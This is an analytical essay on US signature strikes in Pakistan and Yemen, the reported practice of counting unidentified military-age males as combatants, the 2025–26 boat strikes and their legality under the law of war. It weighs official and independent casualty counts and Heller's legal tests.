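# US signature strikes, the counting of military-age males as combatants, and their use as precedent in debates over AI targeting

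## How the United States chose targets it could not name

A signature strike is an attack on people whose identities the attacker does not know, chosen because their behaviour or features match a pattern linked to militants. A "signature" is one observable sign, such as transporting weapons, that the attacker treats as grounds for an attack. The United States made such strikes a regular part of its drone campaign in Pakistan from 2008 and later extended them to Yemen. Officials and journalists contrast them with personality strikes, which aim at a particular person the government has identified and approved as a target. Signature strikes now come up often in arguments about software that selects people for attack, because both involve inferring what a person is from data about their behaviour.

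The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters and to aim only at fighters and military objects. Strictly, a combatant is a member of a state's armed forces in a war between states, but US officials also use the word for members of armed groups such as al-Qaeda whom they consider open to attack. Everyone else is a civilian. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, for instance by firing on troops or laying a bomb. The United States has not ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires attackers to presume a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

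These rules apply only once an armed conflict exists. *Clarifying the Rules for Targeted Killing*, a RAND Corporation study by Davis, McNerney and Greenberg, describes the threshold as violence of a minimum intensity and duration, involving a group organised enough to be a party to the conflict. Outside armed conflict, human rights law allows a state to kill only to protect life and only when no non-lethal means will do. Even within an armed conflict, according to the study, an attacker can target a known operational leader with little legal difficulty, but a person of uncertain identity is a harder case.

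### From named leaders to patterns

The CIA carried out its first drone strike in Pakistan in 2004. Four years later, the strikes had killed only a small number of the people on its list of "high-value targets", according to a New York Times Magazine article that the blog emptywheel quotes. Some attacks fell through while the Americans waited for Pakistani approval, and others because the targets had fled, apparently after a warning.

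President George W. Bush relaxed the targeting rules in early 2008. *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, Zenko's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes a New York Times report from that February that operators no longer had to confirm the identity of a suspected militant leader. They could hit a convoy with "the characteristics of Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run" if they judged the risk to civilians to be low. Bush lowered the threshold again that summer. An unnamed official in his administration called the result a sort of "reasonable man" standard, saying, "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it."

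Zenko thinks the practice is older than this, and counts the first US targeted killing outside a battlefield, in Yemen in November 2002, as a signature strike. That applies the term too broadly, because the CIA was targeting Abu Ali al-Harithi, a known al-Qaeda planner, and fired only after an analyst recognised his voice on a phone call from the car. The CIA did not know who was riding with him, and the strike killed five other men. The case does show an early use of sex to judge who was a bystander. The women in the group had got into a second car, and an unnamed official said there would have been no attack if they had not.

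Barack Obama inherited the relaxed rules in 2009. According to the journalist Daniel Klaidman, whose account Zenko retells, the CIA's deputy director told Obama that the agency could see many "military-age males" associated with terrorist activity without necessarily knowing who they were. The term has no fixed definition, but covers men and older boys who look to be of fighting age. "That's not good enough for me," Obama reportedly said. But he let signature strikes continue in Pakistan, and in April 2012 he authorised the CIA and the military's Joint Special Operations Command to conduct them in Yemen.

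Officials said that the Yemen strikes had to meet stricter conditions. According to a ProPublica overview republished by Common Dreams (2013), the government needed evidence of a threat to the United States or to "U.S. interests", a phrase that can be read broadly. The government also gave the attacks a new name, "terrorist attack disruption strikes". Officials asked Klaidman not to print the name because it was classified.

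### From surveillance to a launch

No published document sets out the full procedure for choosing targets during the busiest years of strikes in Pakistan. Reporters have pieced it together, mostly from anonymous officials.

Target selection began with surveillance. Officials described "days" of drone video, backed by other sources, and one told the Los Angeles Times in 2010 that the targets were people whose actions over time had made the threat obvious. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected these statements but included no on-the-record account, because the Obama administration had never spoken publicly about signature strikes.

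Analysts used the surveillance to build a pattern of life, a record of a person's or group's movements, contacts and habits. Geographical Imaginations, geographer Derek Gregory's blog, describes the tools as continuous video and algorithms that trace individuals and their networks. Most of what outsiders know in detail about this step comes from military operations in Afghanistan, not the CIA's in Pakistan.

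The analysts then looked for a match with one or more signatures. ProPublica's collection for Pakistan includes these:

| Reported signature | Who described it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Convoys resembling those of fleeing al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders | Unnamed US and Pakistani officials | February 2008 |
| "Terrorist training camps" | US diplomatic cable released by WikiLeaks | October 2009 |
| Unknown people assembling a car bomb in a compound | Unnamed officials | May 2010 |
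| Having explosives, or being seen to enter or leave a compound that al-Qaeda was known to use | Unnamed US officials | February 2011 |
| Consorting with known militants | Unnamed high-level official | September 2011 |
| Large groups of armed men | Unnamed intelligence official | March 2012 |
| Being "a male between the ages of 20 and 40" | Cameron Munter, former US ambassador to Pakistan | November 2012 |
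| Armed men boarding pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border, or training | Dennis Blair, former director of national intelligence | January 2013 |

Only two of these people gave their names, and both had left office. The entries differ greatly in strength, from building a car bomb, which is visible preparation for an attack, to being a man of 30, which involves no action. Munter's remark sounds more like a complaint about the programme than a rule from it. Officials also joked that the CIA took three men doing jumping jacks for a training camp. The statements leave out how many signatures an attack needed and how analysts weighed one against another.

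The next step was to judge the risk of civilian casualties, which the 2008 rule, as unnamed officials described it, required only to be low. In 2013 Obama raised the standard to "near certainty" for strikes outside areas of active hostilities. In *Stephen Miller’s hard-line Mexico strategy morphed into deadly boat strikes* (2025), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Todd Huntley, a former military lawyer for special operations forces, explains how this standard worked. To be nearly certain that no civilians were present, the military usually struck in remote areas or at places that only members of the group were known to visit. Identifying the target typically took two sources of intelligence. Huntley was describing the positive identification of individuals, though, so his account fits personality strikes better than signature strikes.

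The last step was approval, which is better documented. Obama's 2013 guidance, which the government released in 2016, contains a procedure for attacking "terrorist targets" other than known high-value individuals. The Intercept (2016) pointed out that such a target could be a vehicle, a building or a group of people behaving suspiciously. The process went through the National Security Council at the White House. Only journalists' accounts cover the years before 2013. PBS, the public broadcaster, reported that operations in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia needed the president's approval, but that in Yemen regional commanders then held the authority over individual strikes.

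### How many strikes were signature strikes

The government has never published a count of signature strikes. The figure that writers cite most often comes from Reuters, which reported in 2010 that of some 500 "militants" killed by drones in Pakistan since 2008, about 8% were top-tier targets or mid-to-high-level organisers. In the version that The Express Tribune printed, Reuters also put this as a ratio, with the CIA having killed about 12 times as many low-level fighters as mid-to-high-level leaders. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller used the 8% figure, in an abstract that Geographical Imaginations reproduces, to support the statement that the "vast majority" of US drone attacks were signature strikes.

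The figure describes the rank of the dead rather than how the CIA chose them, and it counts people, while Heller's claim is about strikes. A missile aimed at one identified leader may also kill his driver and guards. Eight per cent of 500 is about 40 people, and Reuters' own tally, in The Express Tribune's *Drone strikes killed 500 militants* (2010), was at least 110 strikes. If each of the 40 had died in a separate attack aimed at him by name, more than a third of the strikes would have been personality strikes. The figure could also overstate the share of personality strikes, since leaders also died in attacks on unidentified groups. Heller quotes a US official who said in 2011 that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes had.

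The figure of 500 militants killed is an official estimate. Officials also estimated that fewer than 30 civilians had died, while Reuters counted nearly 850 dead. The separate question of how officials decided which of the dead were militants became public in 2012.

Other evidence tends to support Heller's view. Peter Bergen, a journalist who testified to the Senate on the drone war, calculated that about a third of the strikes in Pakistan under Bush killed a militant leader, compared with less than 13% under Obama. AFP's *US drones hit mostly low-level targets* (2011) cites independent estimates that drones killed at least 581 militants there in 2010, of whom two were on a US list of most-wanted terrorists. These numbers have the same weakness as the Reuters figure. The news agency McClatchy obtained more direct evidence in the form of secret US intelligence reports. According to its article,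 which the Peace Economy Project reposted, the reports list unidentified "other militants" and "foreign fighters" among the dead. So the CIA certainly killed people it could not name, and probably did so in most of its strikes after 2008, but no public data establish the proportion.

### Uruzgan and Takhar

The CIA's files on Pakistan remain closed, so the best evidence of how observers interpreted behaviour from the air comes from Afghanistan, where the United States was openly at war and the military investigated its own mistakes. On 21 February 2010, three vehicles carrying 30 civilians were driving down a mountain road in Uruzgan province, several miles from a US Special Forces team that was about to search a village for a bomb factory. A Predator drone followed the vehicles. Its crew was in Nevada, linked by radio to the team and online to image analysts in Florida.

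Geographical Imaginations uses the investigation report to trace how the crew came to see two SUVs and a pick-up as a "convoy", cylindrical objects as rifles and adolescents as "military-aged males". When the passengers prayed, the crew took it as a sign of the Taliban: "seriously, that's what they do". Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a closer reading of the transcript, adds that the infrared camera showed a cold spot on each man's chest. The pilot said that Afghans wrapped things up in their clothes so that a crew could not positively identify them. By that point, the crew would have held either a visible weapon or the lack of one against the passengers.

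After about three hours, an Army captain ordered the attack, relying partly on analysis by a civilian contractor in Florida, according to the Los Angeles Times (2011). The drone crew guided the two Kiowa helicopters that carried out the attack. The number of dead remains uncertain. The newspaper reported at least 15, and the military investigation put it at up to 23. The Army made 23 compensation payments for people killed, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, and flew 12 survivors to hospital. The investigation blamed the drone crew and ground commanders for misidentifying civilians as insurgents, and the NATO commander, General Stanley McChrystal, punished six officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Holder (2022), who studied the investigations and the transcripts, argues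 that the personnel worked together to comply with the law throughout the operation.

The Uruzgan strike shows how a mistake can grow when people interpret each ambiguous sign in light of the one before. It does not provide an error rate for signature strikes, because its circumstances differed from those of a CIA strike in Pakistan. The crew believed that the vehicles threatened American soldiers nearby, and it had hours to decide, whereas the CIA reportedly took days.

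After a strike in Takhar province that September, the NATO-led force announced that it had killed Muhammad Amin, a Taliban deputy shadow governor, and nine other militants. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, whose investigation Geographical Imaginations summarises, found that the man identified as Amin was Zabet Amanullah, the election agent of a parliamentary candidate, and that the others were campaign workers. Special forces had been following phone use and mapping social networks. "We were not tracking the names," one source told Clark, "we were targeting the telephones." NATO stood by its account. The strike was nominally a personality strike, aimed at a known individual, but the identification rested on a pattern of calls, so a name on a target list is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

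### The boat strikes since 2025

On 2 September 2025 the US military began attacking boats it accused of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. By early December 2026 the attacks had killed at least 248 people, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026).

The military apparently knew who was on the first boat. The Independent's *Admiral tells lawmakers that all 11 people on alleged drug boat* relays an NBC report that Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, told lawmakers that all 11 people aboard were on an approved target list and that intelligence officials had confirmed their identities. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the intelligence committee, confirmed in NewsNation's *Sen. Cotton* that US authorities knew who they were. Whether they had gang ties is more disputed.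 According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Bradley described one of the 11 as a member of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua and the other ten as "affiliates". Relatives of two of the dead did not deny the smuggling but said the men had nothing to do with the gang.

For many of the later boats, the United States did not know the identity of everyone aboard. President Donald Trump has said of the targets that "we know everything about them", but Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat who attended a Pentagon briefing to Congress in October 2025, said officials there acknowledged that they did not know the identities of everyone they had killed. They also saw no need to identify people individually before a strike, she said in The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing* (2025). They needed only a connection to a "designated terrorist organization", the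 administration's term for the cartels and gangs on its list. The connection could be "as much as three hops away from a known member", Jacobs told Barnes, Jimison and Mineiro (2025), in *Democrats Condemn Trump Administration for Secrecy on Boat Strikes*. Jacobs opposes the campaign, but five current and former officials gave The Philadelphia Inquirer a matching account of the written order. It requires "reasonable certainty" that the adult males aboard are members or affiliates of a listed group, and "near certainty" that no women, children or civilians are present.

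The officials said that affiliation depended on the boat's route, intercepted communications and the presence of drugs. But *Killing Spree*, a report for the Washington Office on Latin America (Isacson and Walsh, 2026), quotes Senator Tim Kaine as saying in June 2026 that the military uses three secret criteria, and that evidence of narcotics is not among them. The report also cites a Coast Guard letter on 13 months of ordinary interdictions, in which about one in five of the vessels stopped on suspicion had no contraband aboard. This is not the error rate of the strikes, because the military may demand better evidence before it fires than the Coast Guard does before it boards. Mistakes in the strikes are also harder to detect, because sinking a boat usually destroys the evidence that boarding it would reveal.

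Four former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the targeting rules resemble those for signature strikes. *‘Enemy KIA’*, a CNN report by Cohen, Bertrand and colleagues, made the same comparison. So did Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel interviewed for the report, though he allowed that the government might have more direct information and be keeping it secret. The New York Times also made the comparison, according to the summary in torre.news' *Trump’s ‘drug boat’ attacks mirror controversial Obama-era tactic*. The military's own briefers used the phrase "target signature". The term fits strikes where the crew was unknown and the boat was targeted for its behaviour, but it does not fit the first strike if Bradley's account is right. The legal setting also differs, because Congress had authorised force against al-Qaeda but has not authorised it against the cartels. Human Rights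 Watch (2025) argues that there is no armed conflict here and that human rights law governs the killings.

The military has not made public the identities of the people killed in its boat strikes. It called the six people killed in the strike of 30 November 2026, the 73rd it has disclosed, "narco-terrorists" and gave neither their names nor their nationalities, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The Pentagon's 2026 casualty report nonetheless claims that the boat strikes killed no civilians, according to Turse's *Total Whitewash* (2026).

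## Counting the dead: military-age males as combatants by default

On 29 May 2012, the New York Times reported how the Obama administration counted the unidentified people killed in its drone campaign. For *Secret ‘Kill List’ Proves a Test of Obama’s Principles and Will*, Becker and Shane (2012) interviewed three dozen of Obama's current and former advisers. They wrote that he had embraced a disputed method that "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants", unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. They attributed this to "several administration officials", whom they did not name.

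The words "in effect" matter because the officials were describing how the counting worked in practice, and the article quotes no written rule. The article also doesn't define "strike zone", which could mean the spot the missile hit or a whole district where militants lived.

Officials defended the method as "simple logic", saying that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda operative, were "probably up to no good". One official called al-Qaeda "insular" and "paranoid", and said that innocent neighbours did not hitch rides to the border in trucks full of guns and bombs. This argument is reasonable for people in such a truck, but much weaker for people at a market or in a family compound in a district where militants live among everyone else.

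Other officials complained to the White House about the CIA's accounting method. One called it "guilt by association" that had led to "deceptive" estimates. "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are," the official said. Three former senior intelligence officials did not believe a colleague's claim that civilian deaths in Pakistan under Obama were in the "single digits". Two strikes described elsewhere in the article support their doubts, because together they could account for nearly all of a single-digit total. Obama learned within days of taking office that his first strike had killed "a number of innocent Pakistanis", and the August 2009 strike on Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, also killed his wife and, by some reports, other relatives.

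Becker and Shane suggested that the method might partly explain such low figures. The lowest came from John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, who claimed in June 2011 that the strikes had not caused "a single collateral death" in almost a year. Zenko's *How Many Civilians Are Killed by U.S. Drones?* traces how Brennan revised the claim, first to say that the government had found no "credible evidence" of such deaths, and then, in April 2012, that it had had "no information" about any. By then, a lot of information about such deaths was available, though its quality varied.

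Anonymous officials' running totals were hardly more plausible. In May 2010 they estimated that strikes had killed 500 militants and fewer than 30 civilians. By August 2011 their estimate was about 2,000 militants and close to 50 civilians. As Zenko points out, for both estimates to be right, the CIA would have had to kill some 1,500 more militants but only about 20 more civilians in between.

A strike from the year for which Brennan claimed no civilian deaths shows how the counting method could hide them. On 17 March 2011, missiles killed some 40 people at Datta Khel in North Waziristan, and Pakistani security officials at first described the dead as Taliban fighters meeting in a house. Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law's *Living Under Drones* (2012) presents evidence that the missiles hit an open-air bus depot where tribal elders were holding a jirga, a council that settles disputes.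 Some militants probably died too, but the elders were grown men, so they would have been counted as combatants by default under the reported rule.

### Counting or choosing

Becker and Shane described a way of classifying the dead, but some readers took it as a way of choosing whom to kill. Gabor Rona of Human Rights First told ProPublica he had never heard anything like the idea that being a certain age in a certain place "can make you targetable".

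The White House declined to comment on the record. An administration official told ProPublica anonymously that the Times report was "not wrong" in general, but gave a narrower example. If men of fighting age were in a house where the government knew people were building bombs or planning an attack, officials assumed they were all involved. This assumption depends on what is happening in the house as well as on the men's age and sex. An attacker could also make it before firing, so it comes closer to a targeting rule than anything in the Times report.

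Former ambassador Cameron Munter's remark about males aged 20 to 40 is far broader, but it could describe either whom the CIA attacked or whom officials counted as militants afterwards. ProPublica could not establish whether the counting method covered all covert strikes or only the CIA's. It was also unclear whether the method was new. Senator Saxby Chambliss, the senior Republican on the intelligence committee, knew of no change in how the government counted the dead.

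Sarah Shoker's book *Military-Age Males in Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (2021) treats the category as a shorthand that turns sex and age into signs of danger. In practice, such a shorthand can be applied before a strike as easily as after it, and the two uses are hard to separate. Obama had asked to decide personally on any strike for which the CIA lacked "near certainty" that no civilians would die. If the agency applied its counting assumption in advance, a compound holding ten unknown men would have counted as containing no civilians, and he would not have had to decide on the strike. That would explain why Becker and Shane wrote that the method "did little to box him in".

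The published evidence indicates that the United States counted military-age males killed in strikes as combatants by default and, before a strike, made a narrower assumption about men found with known plotters. It does not show that the United States attacked men merely because they were of fighting age.

### Why the count hides mistakes

Suppose a strike kills ten people. Two are women or children, two are militants whom analysts had identified, and six are unidentified men, three of whom are in fact civilians.

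| Treatment of the six unidentified men | Civilians killed | Militants killed |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants unless intelligence clears them (the reported rule) | 2 | 8 |
| Civilians unless intelligence implicates them | 8 | 2 |
| Their true status | 5 | 5 |

The reported rule undercounts civilian deaths by three, and the opposite rule overcounts them by three. Neither total depends on who the six men were. The reported rule would still give two civilian deaths if all six had been farmers, and the opposite rule would still give eight if all six had been bomb-makers. Without further information, the most anyone could honestly report is a range of two to eight civilian deaths.

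The three civilians among the unidentified men are false positives, meaning they were wrongly classified as fighters. To measure how often its signatures were wrong, the CIA would have to divide the number of false positives by the number of unidentified men it had killed. Here that is three out of six, or 50%. Under the reported rule, it would record none out of six unless somebody supplied proof that a man was innocent. If such proof emerged for one in ten of the men wrongly killed, a programme that was wrong half the time would record an error rate of 5%, and it could lower that rate further by investigating less.

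The rule is also circular when applied to signature strikes. The CIA attacks a man because he spends time with militants, then counts him as a militant because he was with them when he died. The CIA would need some other kind of evidence to test its first judgement.

Such evidence was hard to get. US officials told the New York Times in 2011 that the CIA and the National Security Agency watched the aftermath of strikes on video, tracked funerals and intercepted calls and emails about who had died. Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law doubted that this was enough, since phone signals in the area were often poor, few homes had the internet and missiles often burned bodies beyond recognition. They found little sign that US authorities visited the sites or investigated the victims' backgrounds. Surveillance that might well reveal a famous commander's death is less likely to reveal that an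 unknown man was only a farmer.

### Counts from outside the government

The two law schools' human rights clinics began *Living Under Drones* after Reprieve, a British charity, approached Stanford in December 2011. Over nine months they made two research trips to Pakistan and conducted more than 130 interviews. Sixty-nine of these were with people from North Waziristan who had witnessed strikes or surveillance, survived a strike or lost relatives in one.

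The 69 interviewees were not a representative sample, because most were interviewed with the help of the Foundation for Fundamental Rights, a Pakistani legal group that represents drone victims. Nine of the 69 were its clients, and only one of the 69 was a woman. The researchers could not visit the strike sites, but they checked accounts against identity cards, medical records, photographs and pieces of missile.

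The clinics took their death toll from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom in London, rather than from the interviews. The Bureau estimated that the strikes killed 2,562 to 3,325 people in Pakistan between June 2004 and mid-September 2012, including 474 to 881 civilians, 176 of them children. The interviews are better evidence of how people lived with the strikes. Some people avoided jirgas and other gatherings in case a group of men attracted a drone operator's attention, and some were afraid to help the wounded because a second missile might follow.

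Law clinics at Stanford and NYU also warned that US practice might set "dangerous precedents" for other governments at a time when at least 76 countries had acquired drones. Brennan had acknowledged in April 2012 that the United States was setting precedents others might follow. The clinics worried mainly about killing across borders, in secret and with few political consequences. They mentioned growing autonomy in drones only briefly, saying it would probably make these problems worse.

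Most casualty totals come from press reports. *Counting Drone Strike Deaths* (Grut and Shah 2012) examined how reliable such totals are. Working at Columbia Law School's Human Rights Clinic, Grut and Shah reread the sources that three tracking organisations had used for every reported strike in Pakistan in 2011, and recounted the dead. The three organisations were the Bureau; the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank; and the Long War Journal, a project of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

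| Count for Pakistan, 2011 | Civilians reported killed | All people reported killed |
|---|---|---|
| New America Foundation | 3–9 | 366–599 |
| Long War Journal | 30 | 435 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 68–157 | 473–669 |
| Grut and Shah | 72–155 | 456–661 |

The four counts roughly agree on how many people died but differ widely on how many were civilians. The recount's lowest civilian figure is 24 times New America's. New America counted a civilian death only if more than one outlet reported it, and it put another 32 to 66 people in an "unknown" category. The Long War Journal gave single figures and concentrated on US operations and militant leaders. Even so, its editor, Bill Roggio, called the CIA's claim of a year without civilian deaths "absurd", according to *Living Under Drones*. Only the Bureau consistently set out to track civilian deaths, and it sent its own researchers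 to Waziristan.

Grut and Shah also graded the evidence behind each label. The press had named 52 of the reported civilians. Of the 330 to 575 reported militants, 100 to 219 had that label solely on the word of anonymous officials, and for dozens of them the reports gave no other identifying detail. The press counts thus reflect part of the official presumption, because the press reports an unknown man as a militant on an unnamed official's word and as a civilian only if somebody contradicts the official.

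The recount acknowledges that it does not establish the true toll. It measures what the press reported, mostly in English, about a region that few reporters could enter. Some strikes may have gone unreported. Militants sometimes removed bodies before anyone could identify them, and witnesses may have feared retaliation for speaking. These problems could make the count too high or too low.

In discussing people at the edges of an armed group, Grut and Shah cite *The Civilian Impact of Drones*, the Columbia clinic's other 2012 report, written with the Center for Civilians in Conflict. An official may class a man who supplied militants as one of them, while his neighbours call him innocent because he gave only food or medicine, or gave it under duress. Better reporting would not remove this difficulty, because two people who agree on every fact about him may still count him differently.

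### The government's reply

The Obama administration addressed the criticism in a footnote to the White House's 2013 *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force*. It acknowledged that males of military age may be non-combatants and denied that all those near a target "are deemed to be combatants". This denial is compatible with the rule reported in 2012, which did not make every man a combatant either, because it exempted men whom intelligence cleared. The footnote leaves open what officials should assume about a man they know nothing about. The policy also covers only when to use force, not how to count the dead afterwards.

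In July 2016, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published figures in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). The government counted 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from Obama's inauguration to the end of 2015. It estimated that they killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. By these estimates, non-combatants made up between 2% and 5% of the dead.

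The Office of the Director of National Intelligence said its non-combatant range included deaths for which there was "an insufficient basis" to judge the person a combatant. On its face, this reverses the rule reported in 2012. Applied to the strike that killed ten people, it would produce eight civilian deaths if officials had no evidence that the six men were combatants. But if officials accepted presence at a suspected compound as a sufficient basis, the count would return to two. The effect of the new wording therefore depends on what counted as a sufficient basis, which the government did not explain. Common Dreams (2016) also questioned whether "non-combatant" meant the same as "civilian" in international law.

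The government acknowledged that non-governmental organisations commonly arrived at "significantly higher figures" (MPR News, 2016). Grut and Shah's minimum of 72 civilian deaths, for Pakistan in 2011 alone, is higher than the official minimum of 64 for all the countries covered over almost seven years. Officials had long said that outside counts unwittingly relied on militant propaganda, and the government does have video and intercepts that outsiders lack. But it published totals rather than a list of strikes, so outsiders could not check where the two sets of figures differed.

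### Official reporting since 2019

A second summary, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017), covered 53 strikes in 2016. On 6 March 2019, President Trump ended the requirement to publish these summaries with *Executive Order 13862* (2019). A separate law requires the Pentagon to report civilian casualties from military operations, as Military Times (2019) noted, but the revoked section had also covered other agencies, according to Just Security. The CIA's way of counting deaths had troubled officials in 2012, and Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy quoted by Firstpost, took the order as a way to stop reporting deaths from CIA operations without saying so.

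The latest *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), from the Department of War (formerly Defense), lists 153 civilians killed and 243 injured by US operations in 2025, all in three air strikes in Yemen that April. Another 15 incidents in Yemen were still under assessment. *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, puts the toll of the Yemen campaign at 224 or more, in at least 30 incidents. Airwars had referred all three strikes in the department's count to the military.

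The Pentagon's and Airwars' civilian death counts for individual strikes can be close. The Pentagon accepted 80 civilian deaths at the port of Ras Isa, where Airwars counted at least 84, and its figure of five for a strike in Sanaa was higher than Airwars' initial three or four. Much of the gap in the totals seems to come from incidents that the Pentagon has not accepted or has yet to assess. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants the port strike and an attack that killed 68 people at a migrant detention centre investigated as possible war crimes.

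The Department of War accepts a report of civilian casualties if it judges that an operation "more likely than not" caused them. It reaches that judgement when there is reason to believe that the operation did so and no stronger reason to believe that it did not. Evenly balanced evidence therefore favours a finding of civilian harm, but someone must first give a reason to believe that civilians were harmed, so the test can easily miss an unknown man whose death nobody reports.

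However, it does not make every man a combatant. Most of the dead at Ras Isa were port staff, according to Airwars, and many of them were presumably men of working age. They could be identified by their workplace, but men in a pickup truck are rarely so easy to identify. The Pentagon gave no detailed breakdown of the dead by age or sex, so it remains unclear how it classified unidentified men in less obvious settings.

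The same report also covers a strike near El Burr, Somalia, on 1 April 2018. The military had already acknowledged that the strike killed two civilians, a woman and a child. After civil society groups supplied new information, the Department of War re-examined the footage, conducted more interviews and in 2025 added a third civilian, a teenage male, to the count. It did not explain how it had classified him for the previous seven years.

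## When the law of war allows an attack based on behaviour

Under the law of war, the legality of a signature strike depends, as with any other attack, on whether the person attacked is a lawful target. Scholars had hardly examined how this test applies to unidentified people until Heller (2013), in *One Hell of a Killing Machine*, reviewed the signatures that officials had described.

Heller thinks the US government overlooks the difference between violating a state's sovereignty and violating the right to life of the person killed. A strike abroad can do both. The United States invokes self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which may justify using force on the state's territory but does not justify the killing itself. In a lecture summarised by the UCLA International Institute (2013), Heller argued that the killing needs a separate justification. This must come from the law of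 war in an armed conflict and from human rights law elsewhere.

### Heller's two questions

Under the law of war, Heller asks whether the signature, if true, would make a person a lawful target, and whether the evidence shows that this person fits it. A strike is lawful only if both answers are yes. He counted at least 14 signatures and discussed several of them in the lecture:

| Signature | Heller's verdict | Conditions |
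|---|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Adequate | Merely being armed is not enough, since nearly all men in Yemen are |
| Being in a known al-Qaeda compound | Adequate | A mainly civilian compound is a target only while it is in military use |
| Being a military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity | Inadequate | None |
| Consorting with known militants | Inadequate | None |
| Travelling with other armed men in trucks in an area al-Qaeda controls | Inadequate | None |
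| "Facilitating" terrorist activity | Depends on interpretation | Guiding an armed group counts, but feeding or financing it does not |

The UCLA summary attributes the failure of the three inadequate signatures to weak evidence. For military-age males, though, the problem is the signature itself. A drone camera can often establish that someone is a man of about 30 in a particular valley, but he could be either a farmer or a fighter. Consorting with militants has the same defect, because militants also meet relatives, shopkeepers and the elders who settle their disputes.

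The case of the armed men in trucks is less clear-cut. From the air, men delivering rockets to an armed group may look much like tribesmen carrying their own rifles. The weapons signature is therefore only as reliable as the analysts' ability to tell the two apart.

Whether someone can lawfully be attacked for "facilitating" depends on what the term covers, which video cannot settle. Heller would accept an attack on someone who gathers military intelligence in enemy territory or supplies ammunition during fighting, but not on a recruiter, a propagandist or a man who lets fighters stay the night. If US officials used a broader definition, they could correctly identify what each person was doing and still attack people the law protects.

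Heller also doubts that the CIA often had enough evidence. To establish that an unknown man belongs to an armed group, analysts need to track him over time and combine intercepted communications with human sources. Low-level militants were unlikely to get such attention, and Heller thought intercepts and informants were especially scarce in Pakistan's tribal areas and parts of Yemen. Because the CIA's files are secret, this is an inference about how intelligence agencies work. It is in some tension with officials' accounts of days of surveillance, though days of video may still not show whether a man belongs to an armed group.

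While Heller was writing the article, a reader commenting on Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* warned him against treating a journalist's account of what unnamed officials understood to be true as the government's position. Heller replied that critics could take the officials at their word until the government formally disavowed their statements and explained its actual criteria. The White House made the disavowal in a 2013 footnote on military-age males, but it did not publish the signatures.

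Heller also disputes the US view that the law of war governs all the strikes. Where human rights law applies instead, he concludes that most of the signature strikes the law of war would permit are arbitrary killings. In war, a man driving a truckload of weapons is a lawful target even if he threatens nobody at that moment, but outside war the authorities may not kill him for it if they can arrest him. A reader commenting on Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* questioned the draft's claim that a single bystander's death would make a strike unlawful under human rights law, and asked whether the same would apply to an accidental death in a police operation. The objection has some force, but it concerns bystanders and does not affect the stricter test for attacking the target.

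### The case for attacking people without knowing their names

The law of war makes people targetable because they belong to a fighting force or take part in the fighting, and knowing a person's name establishes neither. Armies have rarely known the names of the people they fire at. An infantryman recognises an enemy soldier by his uniform, which is a kind of signature, a visible sign of membership of a fighting force. An artillery crew may never see the enemy at all. Targeted killing, which Blank (2023) describes in *Analyzing the Legality and Effectiveness of U.S. Targeted Killing* as deliberate force against "a designated individual or individuals", is unusual by the standards of most wars.

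Members of armed groups such as al-Qaeda do not usually wear uniforms. If their opponents could attack only people identified by name, rank-and-file members could protect themselves by dressing as civilians. A man driving a car bomb towards a checkpoint could not be attacked until someone identified him. Personality strikes can also go wrong, as the attack on the election workers in Takhar shows. Drone crews often have far longer to watch a target than soldiers on the ground.

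Heller accepts the core of this argument and thinks some signature strikes clearly comply with the principle of distinction. He and the programme's defenders disagree about whether an armed conflict existed in each place, what counts as "facilitating" and how good the evidence was. The comparison with uniforms is weak on the question of evidence. Armies design uniforms to identify their members, and civilians seldom wear them, whereas in Waziristan and Yemen both fighters and civilians carried rifles and drove pickup trucks.

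Armies have also used behavioural tests that hardly anyone would defend now. A reader of Heller's 2012 post quoted a passage about Vietnam from Colin Powell's memoir, in which helicopter pilots fired in front of a suspicious-looking "military-age male". If he moved, they treated it as evidence of hostile intent and fired at him. The test was based on conduct, but it could not distinguish a fighter from a farmer who moved because he was frightened.

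### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

In his lecture, Heller questioned whether the United States demanded enough evidence to rebut the presumption of civilian status. At the time, the US government did not accept that the law contained such a presumption. The usual source for it is Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified. Under that article, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". The protocol governs wars between states, so the article would not directly cover a conflict with al-Qaeda even if the United States had ratified the protocol.

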